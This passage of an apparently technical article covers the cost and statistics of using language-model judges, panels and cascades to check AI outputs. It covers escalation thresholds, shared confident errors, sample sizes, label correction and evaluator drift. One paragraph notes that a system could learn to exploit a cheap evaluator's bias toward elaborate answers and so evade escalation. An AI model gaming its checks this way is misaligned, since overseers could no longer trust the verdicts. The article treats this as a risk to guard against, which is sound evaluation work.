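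A single stronger model can also be better value than a panel. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in reasoning, coding, mathematics and knowledge, JEV was right 78.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were both right 93.1% of the time, and Sol cost half as much. Three evaluators as accurate as JEV would reach 88.2% by majority vote if their errors were independent. Matching the stronger models would take five such evaluators, and the errors of language models on a panel are rarely close to independent.

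A more expensive model doesn't always help, however. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their comparison of rubric evaluators with a higher-priced model from each of the three companies. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 7.5, with a median gain of 0.5. GPT-5.6 Terra cost eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and was 2.1 points more accurate overall, but almost all of that gain came from one dataset of learner essays. The stronger models seem to help most when the evaluator has to work out a verdict, as in a logic puzzle, and less when the difficulty lies in how human raters interpret a scale.

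### Escalating only the doubtful cases

Escalation lets a developer use an expensive evaluator without paying for it on every output. In its simplest form, a panel of three decides by majority vote and calls the third evaluator only when the first two disagree, since otherwise the third can't change the result. In the example with 5% bad outputs and independent errors, the first two disagree on 18.7% of outputs. The panel therefore needs an average of 2.19 calls per output instead of 3 and reaches the same verdicts, though the disputed ones take longer.

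More often, a cheap evaluator judges every output and passes on those where its confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose it is right about a particular output with probability $q$ and the expensive evaluator is right with probability $r$. If a wrong verdict costs $L$ and escalation costs $c$, then escalation pays when

$$(r - q)\,L > c.$$

If escalation costs 1.2 cents and a wrong verdict costs 10 cents, the expensive evaluator has to be at least 12 percentage points more likely to be right for escalation to be worth the money. If a wrong verdict costs $10, an advantage of 0.12 points is enough. Selective escalation therefore saves money mainly when the stakes are moderate. When they are very high, a developer should send the expensive evaluator nearly everything, except outputs on which it is no more likely to be right than the cheap one.

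Rao and Callison-Burch use a simple identity to show when a cascade, as they call this arrangement, is more accurate than the expensive evaluator alone. Both give the same verdict on every escalated output, so they can differ only on the share $s$ that the cheap evaluator keeps:

$$a_{\text{cascade}} - a_{\text{expensive}} = s\,\big(a_{\text{cheap}}^{\text{kept}} - a_{\text{expensive}}^{\text{kept}}\big).$$

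The cascade is more accurate than using the expensive evaluator alone only if the cheap evaluator does better than the expensive one on the outputs it judges without passing on. This can happen if the two make different mistakes, but a more realistic aim is to match the expensive evaluator's accuracy for less money.

### Finding the errors worth escalating

The savings depend on how well the cheap evaluator's confidence predicts its mistakes. Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 mini score each response eight times and used the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. The spread was a poor guide to mistakes. In a random pair of one wrong and one right verdict, the wrong one had the larger spread about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

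They tried several ways of using this signal, and none was worth its cost. One version used the spread to decide how many calls to make to the larger model, within a small budget. It reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost of a single large-model call per response, while the mini model's eight calls alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. Another version blended the two models' scores and reached 80.2% at 6.1 times the cost, while eight calls to the large model reached 81.5% at 5 times. Both versions were tested on only about 340 examples, so the differences in accuracy are uncertain, but the blend would have needed a clear advantage to justify its higher price.

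One reason for the failure is that errors caused by bias recur on every call, so they don't widen the spread of scores or trigger escalation. The other reason, specific to ranking, is that Lail and Markham escalated individual responses, and rescoring one or two of the four rarely changed which came first.

JEV was a better first stage. It returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, which makes it about 277 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and 13 times faster. In Li and colleagues' tests, its confidence was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one 73–88% of the time, depending on the benchmark. It was at least 90% confident on 3,744 of 4,850 outputs, and on these it was right 94.7% of the time, against 94.4% for GPT-6 Astra. On the other 1,106, it was right 67.7% of the time, against 75.0% for GPT-6 Astra. By the identity above, a cascade that sent only those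 1,106 to GPT-6 Astra would be about 0.2 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone.

Li and colleagues then fixed a threshold before testing it on 1,610 new pairs of responses. The cascade escalated 31% of the pairs and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the fee. The fee percentage was higher than the percentage of pairs escalated, probably because difficult pairs also cost more to judge.

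The savings were smaller on two new sets of tasks where JEV trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14 points. With thresholds chosen using 100 labelled pairs from each set, the cascade escalated 74% of 570 pairs, matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly and saved a quarter of the fee. At $12 per 1,000 verdicts, the saving is about $3. If the 200 labels had cost $1 each, the cascade would have needed around 66,000 verdicts to recover the $200. A change to either model could mean paying for new labels.

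With about 100 labels, a developer who picked the threshold that looked best had a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring the threshold to be accurate enough even by a cautious estimate reduced that risk to about 5%.

An accurate evaluator may be a poor first stage if it is often confident when wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than JEV on both sets of response pairs, but it was at least 90% confident in 53% of its errors on RewardBench and 68% on JudgeBench. For JEV, the figures were 21% and 12%. Of eight cheap or open models that Li and colleagues tried as a first stage, only JEV stayed within two points of GPT-6 Astra on both benchmarks while saving at least 30% of the fee on each.

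### Confident mistakes

A cascade can't correct an error that the cheap evaluator makes with high confidence, because the output never reaches the expensive one. Sending the output on may not help either. JEV was completely confident on 2,332 of the 4,850 outputs, and about 2% of those verdicts didn't match the labels. GPT-6 Astra and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332. Some of these apparent shared errors are faults in the labels. On one of the benchmarks, a person re-examined 26 answers where both models had disagreed with the label and found that the evidence didn't support the label in 24 of them.

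Rao and Callison-Burch looked for shared confident errors more directly, using JEV and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider. They took each model's 12 most confident errors on seven datasets with graded scales and compared them with the verdicts of the three language models described earlier. The language models gave the same wrong verdict as JEV 96.0% of the time and as the Decider 86.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, about half of the verdicts would have matched, based on how often the language models gave the same wrong answers elsewhere.

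The higher-priced models did little better, repeating 94.8% of JEV's confident errors. However, some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of the criteria. Where several people had rated the output, they disagreed with one another on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors.

Because the evaluators shared so many errors, cascades could improve accuracy only slightly. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold in hindsight, no cascade with the cheaper language models beat the best single evaluator by more than 2.7 points. With the higher-priced models, the largest gain over the best single evaluator at either price level was 1.7 points. But on seven of the nine datasets, a cascade starting with JEV cost less than half as much as the best language model, and its accuracy was between 1.8 points lower and 1.2 points higher.

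These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' more favourable ones, since both studies found that cascades cut costs substantially and added little accuracy. The expensive model helped more in Li and colleagues' study because many of the tasks required working out an answer. Below 60% confidence, for example, it was right on 63 of the 96 outputs that JEV got wrong.

A cheap first stage is riskier when outputs are written to impress. At 90% confidence or above, JEV's error rate was 7.9% when the worse of two answers was more elaborate and 1.5% when the better one was. GPT-6 Astra was much less susceptible. A system that learns which answers pass the first stage could exploit this weakness without triggering escalation. A developer can guard against this by also escalating a random sample of confident verdicts, which adds a few expensive calls.

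### A guarantee for the outputs that get a verdict

None of these cascades guarantees a particular level of accuracy. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed one that does, by allowing it to leave some outputs unjudged. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human raters, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The method then sets a threshold for each model:

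1. Collect about 500 outputs with human labels and record the model's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very strict threshold and count how often the model disagrees with people on the outputs above it.
3. Calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before this rate exceeds the target.

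The third step builds in a safety margin. If 200 labelled outputs are above the threshold, a single model with a 90% agreement target and a 10% acceptable risk of missing it can disagree with people on at most 14, or 7%. For a cascade, the method repeats the steps for each model on the outputs that earlier models left, and divides the acceptable risk among the models. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the models' rates, so if each model meets the target, the cascade does too.

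Jung and colleagues measure confidence by prompting the model several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the probabilities. On one set of chatbot comparisons, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 22 percentage points to 10.

One study tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 random splits of the data. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade met the target in 91% of splits and gave a verdict on 63% of comparisons, using GPT-4 for less than a fifth of those. On Reddit summaries, with a target of 90%, it met the target in 90.8% of splits and gave a verdict on 56% of comparisons.

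Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many times each model runs. For the Chatbot Arena result, it used five prompts per model and cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every comparison. With a single prompt, it cost 34% less than GPT-4 and still judged 61% of comparisons.

The larger expense is likely to be human review of the outputs that the cascade leaves without a verdict. If a person judges this remaining 37% at 50 cents each, that adds more than 18 cents per output, averaged over all outputs. These outputs are also harder for people to judge. On average, 82% of raters agreed with the majority on the comparisons that the cascade skipped, compared with 90% on those it judged, so one reviewer may not be enough for the skipped ones.

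The guarantee has more serious limits when the stakes are high. It treats every disagreement as equally bad, so the 10% disagreement it permits could include all of the most harmful errors. Labelling also becomes expensive at strict targets. To guarantee 99.9% agreement with a 10% risk of failure, a single model would need about 2,300 labelled outputs above the threshold without one disagreement. Butler and Finelli describe the same problem for life-critical software, where the required failure rates are far lower.

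The guarantee also assumes that the labelled outputs resemble those the evaluators will judge later. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting the thresholds on responses from some chatbots and then judging responses from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of trials, but when the target was 85%, it judged 55% of comparisons instead of 63%.

### Escalating to people in content moderation

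Content moderation is one of the few fields with a published estimate of what both errors and human review cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small statistical model trained to predict when a language model's moderation verdict is wrong and a person should review it. The researchers, several of whom work at the moderation company Zefr, estimated the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave, and the cost of a review from reviewers' time and wages. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so even if reviewers are always right, reviews pay for themselves only when at least 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong.

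In a test on English texts with GPT-4o mini, the reported cost was $127 with no review, $132 with the best simple escalation rule and $38 with the new method. These figures overstate the savings because the formula counts each caught error twice, first by leaving it out of the losses and then by subtracting its cost again. The method's 148 reviews, at about 54 cents each, would alone have cost $80, which is more than the $38 reported for the method.

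The full cost can be calculated from the published accuracy scores. Of 900 verdicts, 150 were wrong. The method escalated 105 of those, along with 43 correct ones, and missed the other 45 errors. Reviews and missed errors together cost about $118, 7% less than having no review. The simple rule would have cost about $207, much more than no review, because it escalated 331 verdicts and only 117 of them were wrong.

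Even the 7% depends on how often the language model errs. Bachar and colleagues fixed the number of errors in the test set at 150, or one verdict in six. If the method catches the same share of errors and escalates the same share of correct verdicts as in that test, it saves money only when more than about 13% of verdicts are wrong. On videos, the method was no cheaper than the best simple rule for three of nine language models, even by the original formula.

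Bachar and colleagues suggest using the method for fraud detection and medical triage, but they tested it only on moderation. They acknowledge that they used fixed prices although real errors vary in severity. A wrongly approved threat of violence and a wrongly approved insult both counted as a loss of about 85 cents. If threats had a higher price, more reviews would be worth their cost, but only if the method can pick out the threats that the language model misjudges.

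## How to test whether a panel helps

Whether a panel is worth its cost depends on error rates that a developer has to measure. A testable claim specifies the outputs, the reference label, the comparison, the budget and the smallest gain that matters, so "a panel makes our checks more reliable" is too vague. A developer could instead test whether a majority vote of three named models on customer-service replies matches the joint verdict of two trained reviewers at least 2 percentage points more often than three calls to the best of those models, for the same total cost.

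The smallest accuracy gain that would justify using a panel should be based on costs. If a wrong verdict costs 50 cents on average and the panel adds one cent per output, a gain of less than 2 percentage points isn't worth the money, even if it is real.

A developer should settle all this before seeing any results, because there are many ways to find a gain afterwards. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares strategies for reducing evaluators' biases, reports seven significance tests without correcting for their number. If none of the strategies worked, seven independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. Researchers can also register their plan publicly in advance, as *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) did for comparisons of AI systems under judges from different providers.

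### A design in six steps

1. Draw outputs at random from those the evaluators will judge in use, and divide them at random into a development part and a test part.
2. Run every candidate evaluator on every output and store each verdict, so that any panel can be assembled later without new calls.
3. Use the development part to choose the panel's members, weights and combining rule, and also to choose the best single evaluator.
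4. Add rivals that cost as much as the panel, such as repeated calls to its best member or one call to a stronger model.
5. On the test part, compare the panel with each rival output by output, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
6. Report misses and false alarms separately, grouped by how much harm each error would do.

Choosing evaluators on one set of outputs and testing them on another guards against luck. Suppose 20 evaluators are each right 80% of the time and err independently. On 100 outputs, the best of them will seem to be right about 87% of the time. Luck also inflates the score of a panel picked from hundreds of combinations. Because the best single evaluator's score is inflated when it is picked in hindsight, more of Donghwan Kim's panels beat their best member on held-out items than on the items used to pick that member.

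Missing verdicts can also distort the comparison. Rao and Callison-Burch left most abstentions and failed calls out of each evaluator's total, so they compared two evaluators only on outputs that both had scored. This is fair on those outputs, but it can hide an evaluator that fails to return verdicts mainly on hard ones. A developer should treat a missing verdict as the real system would, for example by rejecting the output.

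When evaluators choose between two responses, the test should show each pair in both orders. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) did this with judges from four families of open models, and 55.4% of the choices changed when the order was reversed. Random noise alone would not push this figure above 50%, so the position of a response influenced the verdicts.

Comparing two separate sets of calls to the same evaluator is a useful check on the test itself, because there is no real difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent by running its comparison on two samples from the same model. If one set appears to beat the other by more than chance allows, the procedure is faulty.

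### How many outputs the test needs

On each output, the panel can be right where the single evaluator is wrong (+1), wrong where it is right (−1), or no different (0). If the two differ on a share $d$ of outputs and the panel's true gain is $\delta$, this score has a mean of $\delta$ and a variance of $d - \delta^2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain (a power of 80%) with a 5% false-positive rate, the test needs about

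$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

outputs. This is a special case of a formula that Miller gives for comparing two models on the same questions.

| Share of outputs on which they differ | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |

Testing the single evaluator and the panel on the same outputs greatly reduces the number of outputs needed. A developer who tested an evaluator with 80% accuracy on one set of outputs and a panel with 82% accuracy on another would need about 6,000 outputs in each set to detect the difference reliably.

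Many published tests are too small to detect the gains they are meant to measure. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* beat its best member by two items out of 1,000, or 0.2 percentage points, while the results on 11 items depended on how ties were broken. If the panel and its best member differed on 10% of items, detecting a true gain of that size would take about 196,000 items. *Judging the Judges* used 400 items. With 45 disagreements between two strategies, one would have to win at least 30 of them, a lead of 3.75 percentage points over all 400 items, to pass the paper's significance test.

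With yes-or-no verdicts, the developer can measure the panel's gain in accuracy by labeling only the outputs on which the panel and the single evaluator disagree. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those outputs can't affect the difference. In the example with 1,950 outputs, only the 195 disagreements need reference labels. People should label them without knowing which verdict came from the panel. Measuring either evaluator's own accuracy also requires labels for a random sample of the outputs they agree on.

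A panel may help even if its measured gain isn't statistically significant. With 300 outputs and 10% disagreement, the confidence interval extends about 3.6 points either way, so a measured gain of zero is compatible with a true gain of 3 points. The developer can conclude that a panel isn't worth buying only if the whole interval lies below the smallest gain that matters.

These numbers assume the outputs are independent. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard errors on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A test with that much overlap would need nine times as many outputs. The same problem arises when evaluators grade several replies to one prompt or several criteria for one reply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an estimate by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines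 report standard errors 40–60% too small. A supposed 95% confidence interval would then contain the true value only 57–76% of the time.

### Rare errors and planted ones

An average gain is weak evidence about rare, severe errors. If an evaluator misses a share $p$ of bad outputs, the chance that it misses none of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so an evaluator that misses none of $n$ bad outputs has only been shown, with 95% confidence, to have a miss rate below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 bad outputs with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss. If 1% of outputs are bad, someone would have to check about 300,000 outputs to find 3,000 bad ones.

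Comparing two miss rates can be much easier than showing that one is very low. If a single evaluator misses 20% of severe faults, a panel misses 10%, and their verdicts differ on 14%, about 100 faults are enough to detect the difference. But if only one output in a thousand has such a fault, finding 100 means checking about 100,000 outputs.

Developers plant errors in outputs, as Apollo did with leaked passwords and unauthorized deletions. This gives them as many test cases as they need, and they know the correct verdict for each planted error. The results apply to real errors only if the planted ones are just as hard to spot and several evaluators are just as likely to miss the same one.

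Suppose 80% of real faults are visible in the text, and each of three evaluators independently misses 10% of those. The other 20% depend on facts that the evaluators can't check, and all three miss the same 90% of those. In a test that plants only visible faults, a majority vote cuts misses from 10% to 2.8%, a reduction of 72%. On real faults, it cuts misses from 26% to 20.2%, a reduction of 22%. A language model asked to plant errors will probably choose ones that language models recognize, so a test that uses them is likely to overestimate how much the panel helps.

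The number of planted errors can also overstate how much a test shows. If a developer makes 3,000 faulty outputs by applying 30 templates 100 times each, and evaluators either catch or miss all the outputs from a template, the test has only 30 independent cases. Finding no misses then puts an upper bound of about 10% on the miss rate. Planted errors also don't measure false alarms, which requires good outputs. The unedited originals can be used if somebody has checked them, since an evaluator that objects to one may have found a real fault.

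The best safeguard is to collect every real fault found in use, through complaints or incidents, and test the evaluators on those separately. The sample will be small and biased towards faults that people notice, but it can reveal weaknesses that adding more planted errors would not. For example, an evaluator might catch 99% of planted errors but only half of the real ones.

### When the reference labels are wrong

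Wrong labels do the least damage when they are unrelated to the evaluators' errors. If a share $\varepsilon$ of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, the measured gain is $(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ times the true gain. With 10% wrong labels, a true gain of 2 points is measured as 1.6 points. The two evaluators still differ on the same 10% of outputs, so detecting the smaller measured gain takes about 3,060 outputs instead of 1,950.

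Labels that share the panel's mistakes can make the panel look more accurate than a single evaluator when it isn't. Suppose the two disagree on 10% of outputs and each is right on half of those. If a model supplies the labels and they match the panel's verdict on 65% of the disagreements, the panel appears to be 3 percentage points more accurate. Testing on more outputs makes this false gain more statistically significant without removing it.

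An evaluator can also score lower because it is better than the labeller. If a labelling model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, an evaluator that gave the same answers would match 100% of its labels. One that corrected half of the labeller's mistakes and made no new ones would match 90%, and a perfect evaluator would match 80%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such labels completely reverse the ranking of evaluated models if every model is right wherever the labeller is. The paper also reports a test that used Llama 3 70B's answers as labels for the ten leading models on MMLU. Llama was right 79% of the time, but ranking the models by its labels put them badly out of order.

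Model-made labels are common because human labels are expensive. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls the labels "a real weakness". The judges also came from the same model family as the agents they checked.

It is hard to measure how much judges favour models from their own family, because they may prefer those models' answers simply for being good. Awuni and colleagues found that one common measure of family preference correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. They therefore compared how judges from different families rated the same family's answers. Judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, which is more than many of the gains reported for panels.

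Adding judges doesn't remove the need for labels. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that judges' scores alone generally don't reveal how good a system is, however many judges there are. When only two scores are possible, the scores can still reveal which of two systems is better, provided a judge treats both systems alike and gives better answers higher scores. With three or more possible scores, even the systems' order can be ambiguous.

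For example, suppose a judge gives system A's answers a 1, 2 or 3 at rates of 20%, 60% and 20%, and system B's at rates of 35%, 25% and 40%. If the judge is always right, B is better, with an average of 2.05 against 2.00. If the judge scores 30% of the answers that deserve a 1 as a 2, and is otherwise right, A is better, with an average of 1.91 against 1.90. Collecting more scores from this judge would not show which case is true, but a modest number of trusted labels could.

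### Correcting cheap verdicts with trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines many cheap verdicts with a few trusted labels. It estimates an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are acceptable. The evaluator judges $N$ outputs without labels and $n$ outputs with labels, and the labelled ones show how far its verdicts are off on average:

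$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{g}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j - h_j).$$

Here $\tilde{g}_i$ and $g_j$ are the evaluator's verdicts on unlabelled and labelled outputs, and $h_j$ is the trusted label. The estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the evaluator is, as long as both sets of outputs come from the same population.

Suppose a panel accepts 80% of 10,000 replies. On another 300, it accepts 81% while people accept 75%, a difference of 6 points. The estimated share of replies that people would accept is therefore 80 − 6 = 74%. If the panel and the people disagree on 12% of the 300, the standard error of this estimate is 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 using the human labels alone. Without the panel, it would take about 460 human labels to get the same precision.

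If the evaluator is poor, its noise can make the estimate worse than one based on the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by weighting the verdicts according to how well they track the labels. In the example, the best weight is 0.71, which makes the 300 labels as good as about 520. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a planning rule that plentiful verdicts reduce the number of labels needed by a share equal to $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the number needed by about half.

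The same rule applies to the gain from a panel, where the quantity to predict is the difference in correctness between the panel and the single evaluator. Suppose each is right on half of their disagreements, and a stronger model identifies which is right 85% of the time. Its predictions then have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth, so about 100 human labels could replace 195, provided the stronger model has many more disagreements to judge.

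An older correction from epidemiology uses the evaluator's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of outputs the evaluator accepts, $q_1$ the share of good outputs it accepts and $q_0$ the share of bad outputs it rejects. In the example above, people and the panel both accept 72% of the replies, so $q_1$ is 0.96 and $q_0$ is 0.64, and the corrected share is 73.3%.

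*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates to compare two systems. Suppose 75% of a second system's replies are acceptable, as with the first, but its bad replies are more polished, so the panel rejects only 50% of them. The panel accepts 84.5% of the second system's replies, and correcting that figure with the first system's error rates gives 80.8%. This estimate is almost 6 points too high, so each system needs its own labels.

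### Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive raters

A developer who can choose how many labels to buy has to decide how to split the money. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best split when every output gets a cheap verdict and a random share also gets an expensive one. If the cheap verdict costs $c_g$, the expensive one costs $c_h$, the expensive ratings have variance $V$ and the mean squared difference between the two is $M$, the best share is

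$$\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{M}{V - M}}.$$

If $M$ is close to or larger than $V$, the cheap rater doesn't help, and the whole budget should go to the expensive one.

For yes-or-no verdicts, $M$ is the share of outputs on which the raters disagree, so we can also use the formula to check whether a panel is worth using as the cheap rater. Suppose people accept 75% of outputs. A single evaluator costs 1.2 cents and disagrees with people on 12% of outputs, while a panel costs 3.6 cents and disagrees on 10%. The table shows how much each saves compared with reaching the same precision from human labels alone.

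| Price of a human label | Saving with the single evaluator | Saving with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 26% |
| $10 | 33% | 41% |

A panel that triples the price of the automated verdicts for a 2-point gain is hardly worthwhile when labels cost $1 each, but it is clearly the better choice when experts provide the labels at $10 each.

A more elaborate method collects expensive ratings more often where the cheap rater is likely to be wrong. The chance of collecting one is proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which the method always collects one. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides each correction by the chance that the expensive rating was collected. It therefore multiplies the correction by 2 for an uncertain output with a 50% chance of getting an expensive rating, and by 20 for a confident one with a 5%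 chance.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this by estimating how often the expensive rater, a majority vote of ten calls to Gemini 1.5 Flash, would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model. With settings learned from comparisons of other models, the method reached a typical error of 5 percentage points for about 40% of the usual budget. It needed about 50% on a subset containing only the quarter of comparisons that looked easiest and the quarter that looked hardest. The gains were smaller when the method first had to learn its settings from 200 expensive ratings. Its estimates of where the cheap rater would err were far from perfect, and a version that knew the true errors often did much better.

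With several evaluators, the best combination depends on the budget. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares two chatbots using 250 human labels and a separate budget for verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the standard methods, Flash alone was best on a small budget and both models together on a large one. Pro alone was never best, because it cost more and its verdicts tracked the human labels no better. The paper's method, which sets how many outputs go to each model or to both, beat all of these at every budget. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by choosing the evaluators separately for each output.

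In a second experiment, Cowen-Breen and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro think for 125 to 500 words before judging mathematical proofs. Longer thinking made its verdicts more accurate but didn't generally make them less biased, so the correction from trusted labels was still needed.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge's yes-or-no verdicts can reduce the number of trusted labels needed to evaluate a system. No unbiased method can reduce this number by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts and the trusted labels, however many verdicts it uses. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the system, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

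The reason is that such a judge raises too many false alarms. Suppose 10% of the system's outputs are bad and the judge errs on at least 10% of outputs. The bad outputs consist of those it catches and those it misses, and its errors consist of its misses and its false alarms. If there are at least as many errors as bad outputs, there must be at least as many false alarms as catches. At most half of the outputs it rejects are therefore really bad. For yes-or-no verdicts, the squared correlation is a product of two differences:

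$$\rho^2 = \big[P(\text{bad}\mid\text{rejected}) - P(\text{bad}\mid\text{accepted})\big]\,\big[P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{bad}) - P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{good})\big].$$

If the judge does better than chance, both differences are positive. The first is at most one half and the second at most one, so their product is at most one half. In the best case here, the judge rejects all the bad outputs and an equal number of good ones, which gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.44 and makes each label worth 1.8.

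The theorem also applies to a panel's combined verdict. A panel that raises $\rho^2$ from 0.40 to 0.44 makes each label worth 1.8 instead of 1.7, which reduces the number of labels needed by about 7%. If the judge makes half as many errors as the system, the limit rises from two to four.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gains were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, each label was worth less than two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of a label for some chatbots but never fully doubled it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the value of a label, but it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

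When judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, it is reasonable to assume that the judge errs at least as often as the system. That assumption fails when checking is much easier, as with code that a test program can run, and the judge can then reduce the number of labels needed by more. The limit also applies only to estimating averages, so a judge that hardly reduces the number of labels needed to measure a system may still be useful for stopping individual bad outputs.

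### Whether an evaluator can replace a person

Sometimes the alternative to a panel is hiring another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for comparing a model with a human annotator. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 outputs. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares, for each output, how well the model and that annotator agree with the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both.

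Because a model is cheaper than a person, the test allows it to do worse by a set margin. Suppose the model does at least as well as the first annotator on 80% of outputs, the annotator does at least as well as the model on 85%, and the margin is 10 points. The model's rate is 5 points lower in this sample, so it beats the annotator only if there are enough outputs to rule out a true shortfall of 10 points or more. The test repeats this comparison for every annotator and corrects for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

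Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine datasets with some prompt, but none passed on MT-Bench, where the annotators were experts. They also built ensembles that took the most common verdict across models and prompts. They tested these on five datasets, using random samples of 100 outputs and three annotators. Overall, the ensembles did no better than single models shown four worked examples. On summaries, GPT-4o mini with examples beat 77% of annotators on average, while the ensemble of all models beat 2%. The ensemble was the best option on a word-association task, but it beat only 24% of annotators and would usually have failed.

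A model can pass the test while being noticeably worse than an expert, because Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 points for experts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests replacing people only where the criteria are clear and errors do little harm. The test also doesn't show whether a panel is better than one of its members, since both can pass. To find out, the developer has to compare the two on the same outputs, and repeat the comparison when the models change.

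## When the system or its evaluators keep changing

A test of a panel covers particular versions of the evaluators and the system they check, with particular prompts and settings. Providers and developers keep changing all of these, and how much of the old test remains useful depends on what changed.

### What each kind of change makes stale

| What changes | What goes stale | What the developer can keep |
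|---|---|---|
| The checked system | Every evaluator's error rates, the error correlations, and the weights and thresholds based on them | The labelling guidelines |
| The inputs | The share of bad outputs, overall error rates, escalation thresholds | Error rates for kinds of input that the old test covered |
| One evaluator | Its error rates, its correlations with the other members, weights and thresholds | The reference labels and the other members' verdicts |
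| The standard | The reference labels and everything calculated from them | The outputs, and any labels the new standard doesn't affect |

A changed evaluator usually takes the least work to handle. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that a developer can run the new evaluator on outputs that people have already labelled. In a panel of nine, the developer then updates only that evaluator's error rates and its error correlations with the other eight members, which are 8 of the panel's 36 correlations. A new version of the system being checked usually requires new labels, because nobody has labelled its outputs yet.

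An evaluator's overall accuracy can fall when the mix of inputs changes, even if it judges each kind of input as well as before. Suppose it is right on 95% of replies about deliveries and 75% of replies about refunds. If refunds rise from 10% to 50% of the total, its overall accuracy falls from 93% to 85%. A developer who recorded the two rates separately can calculate the new overall accuracy without new labels, unless customers start asking about something the test never covered.

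Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured what happens to judges when the system they check improves. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by weaker, mostly older models, then tested them on pairs from stronger ones. On competition-style mathematics, accuracy fell for all three base models and all three training methods. Part of the drop may be only because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, so it is fairer to compare different judges on the same test. On the stronger models' answers, judges trained on such answers beat those trained on the weaker models' answers by up to 7.6 percentage points. The two groups did about equally well on the weaker models' answers.

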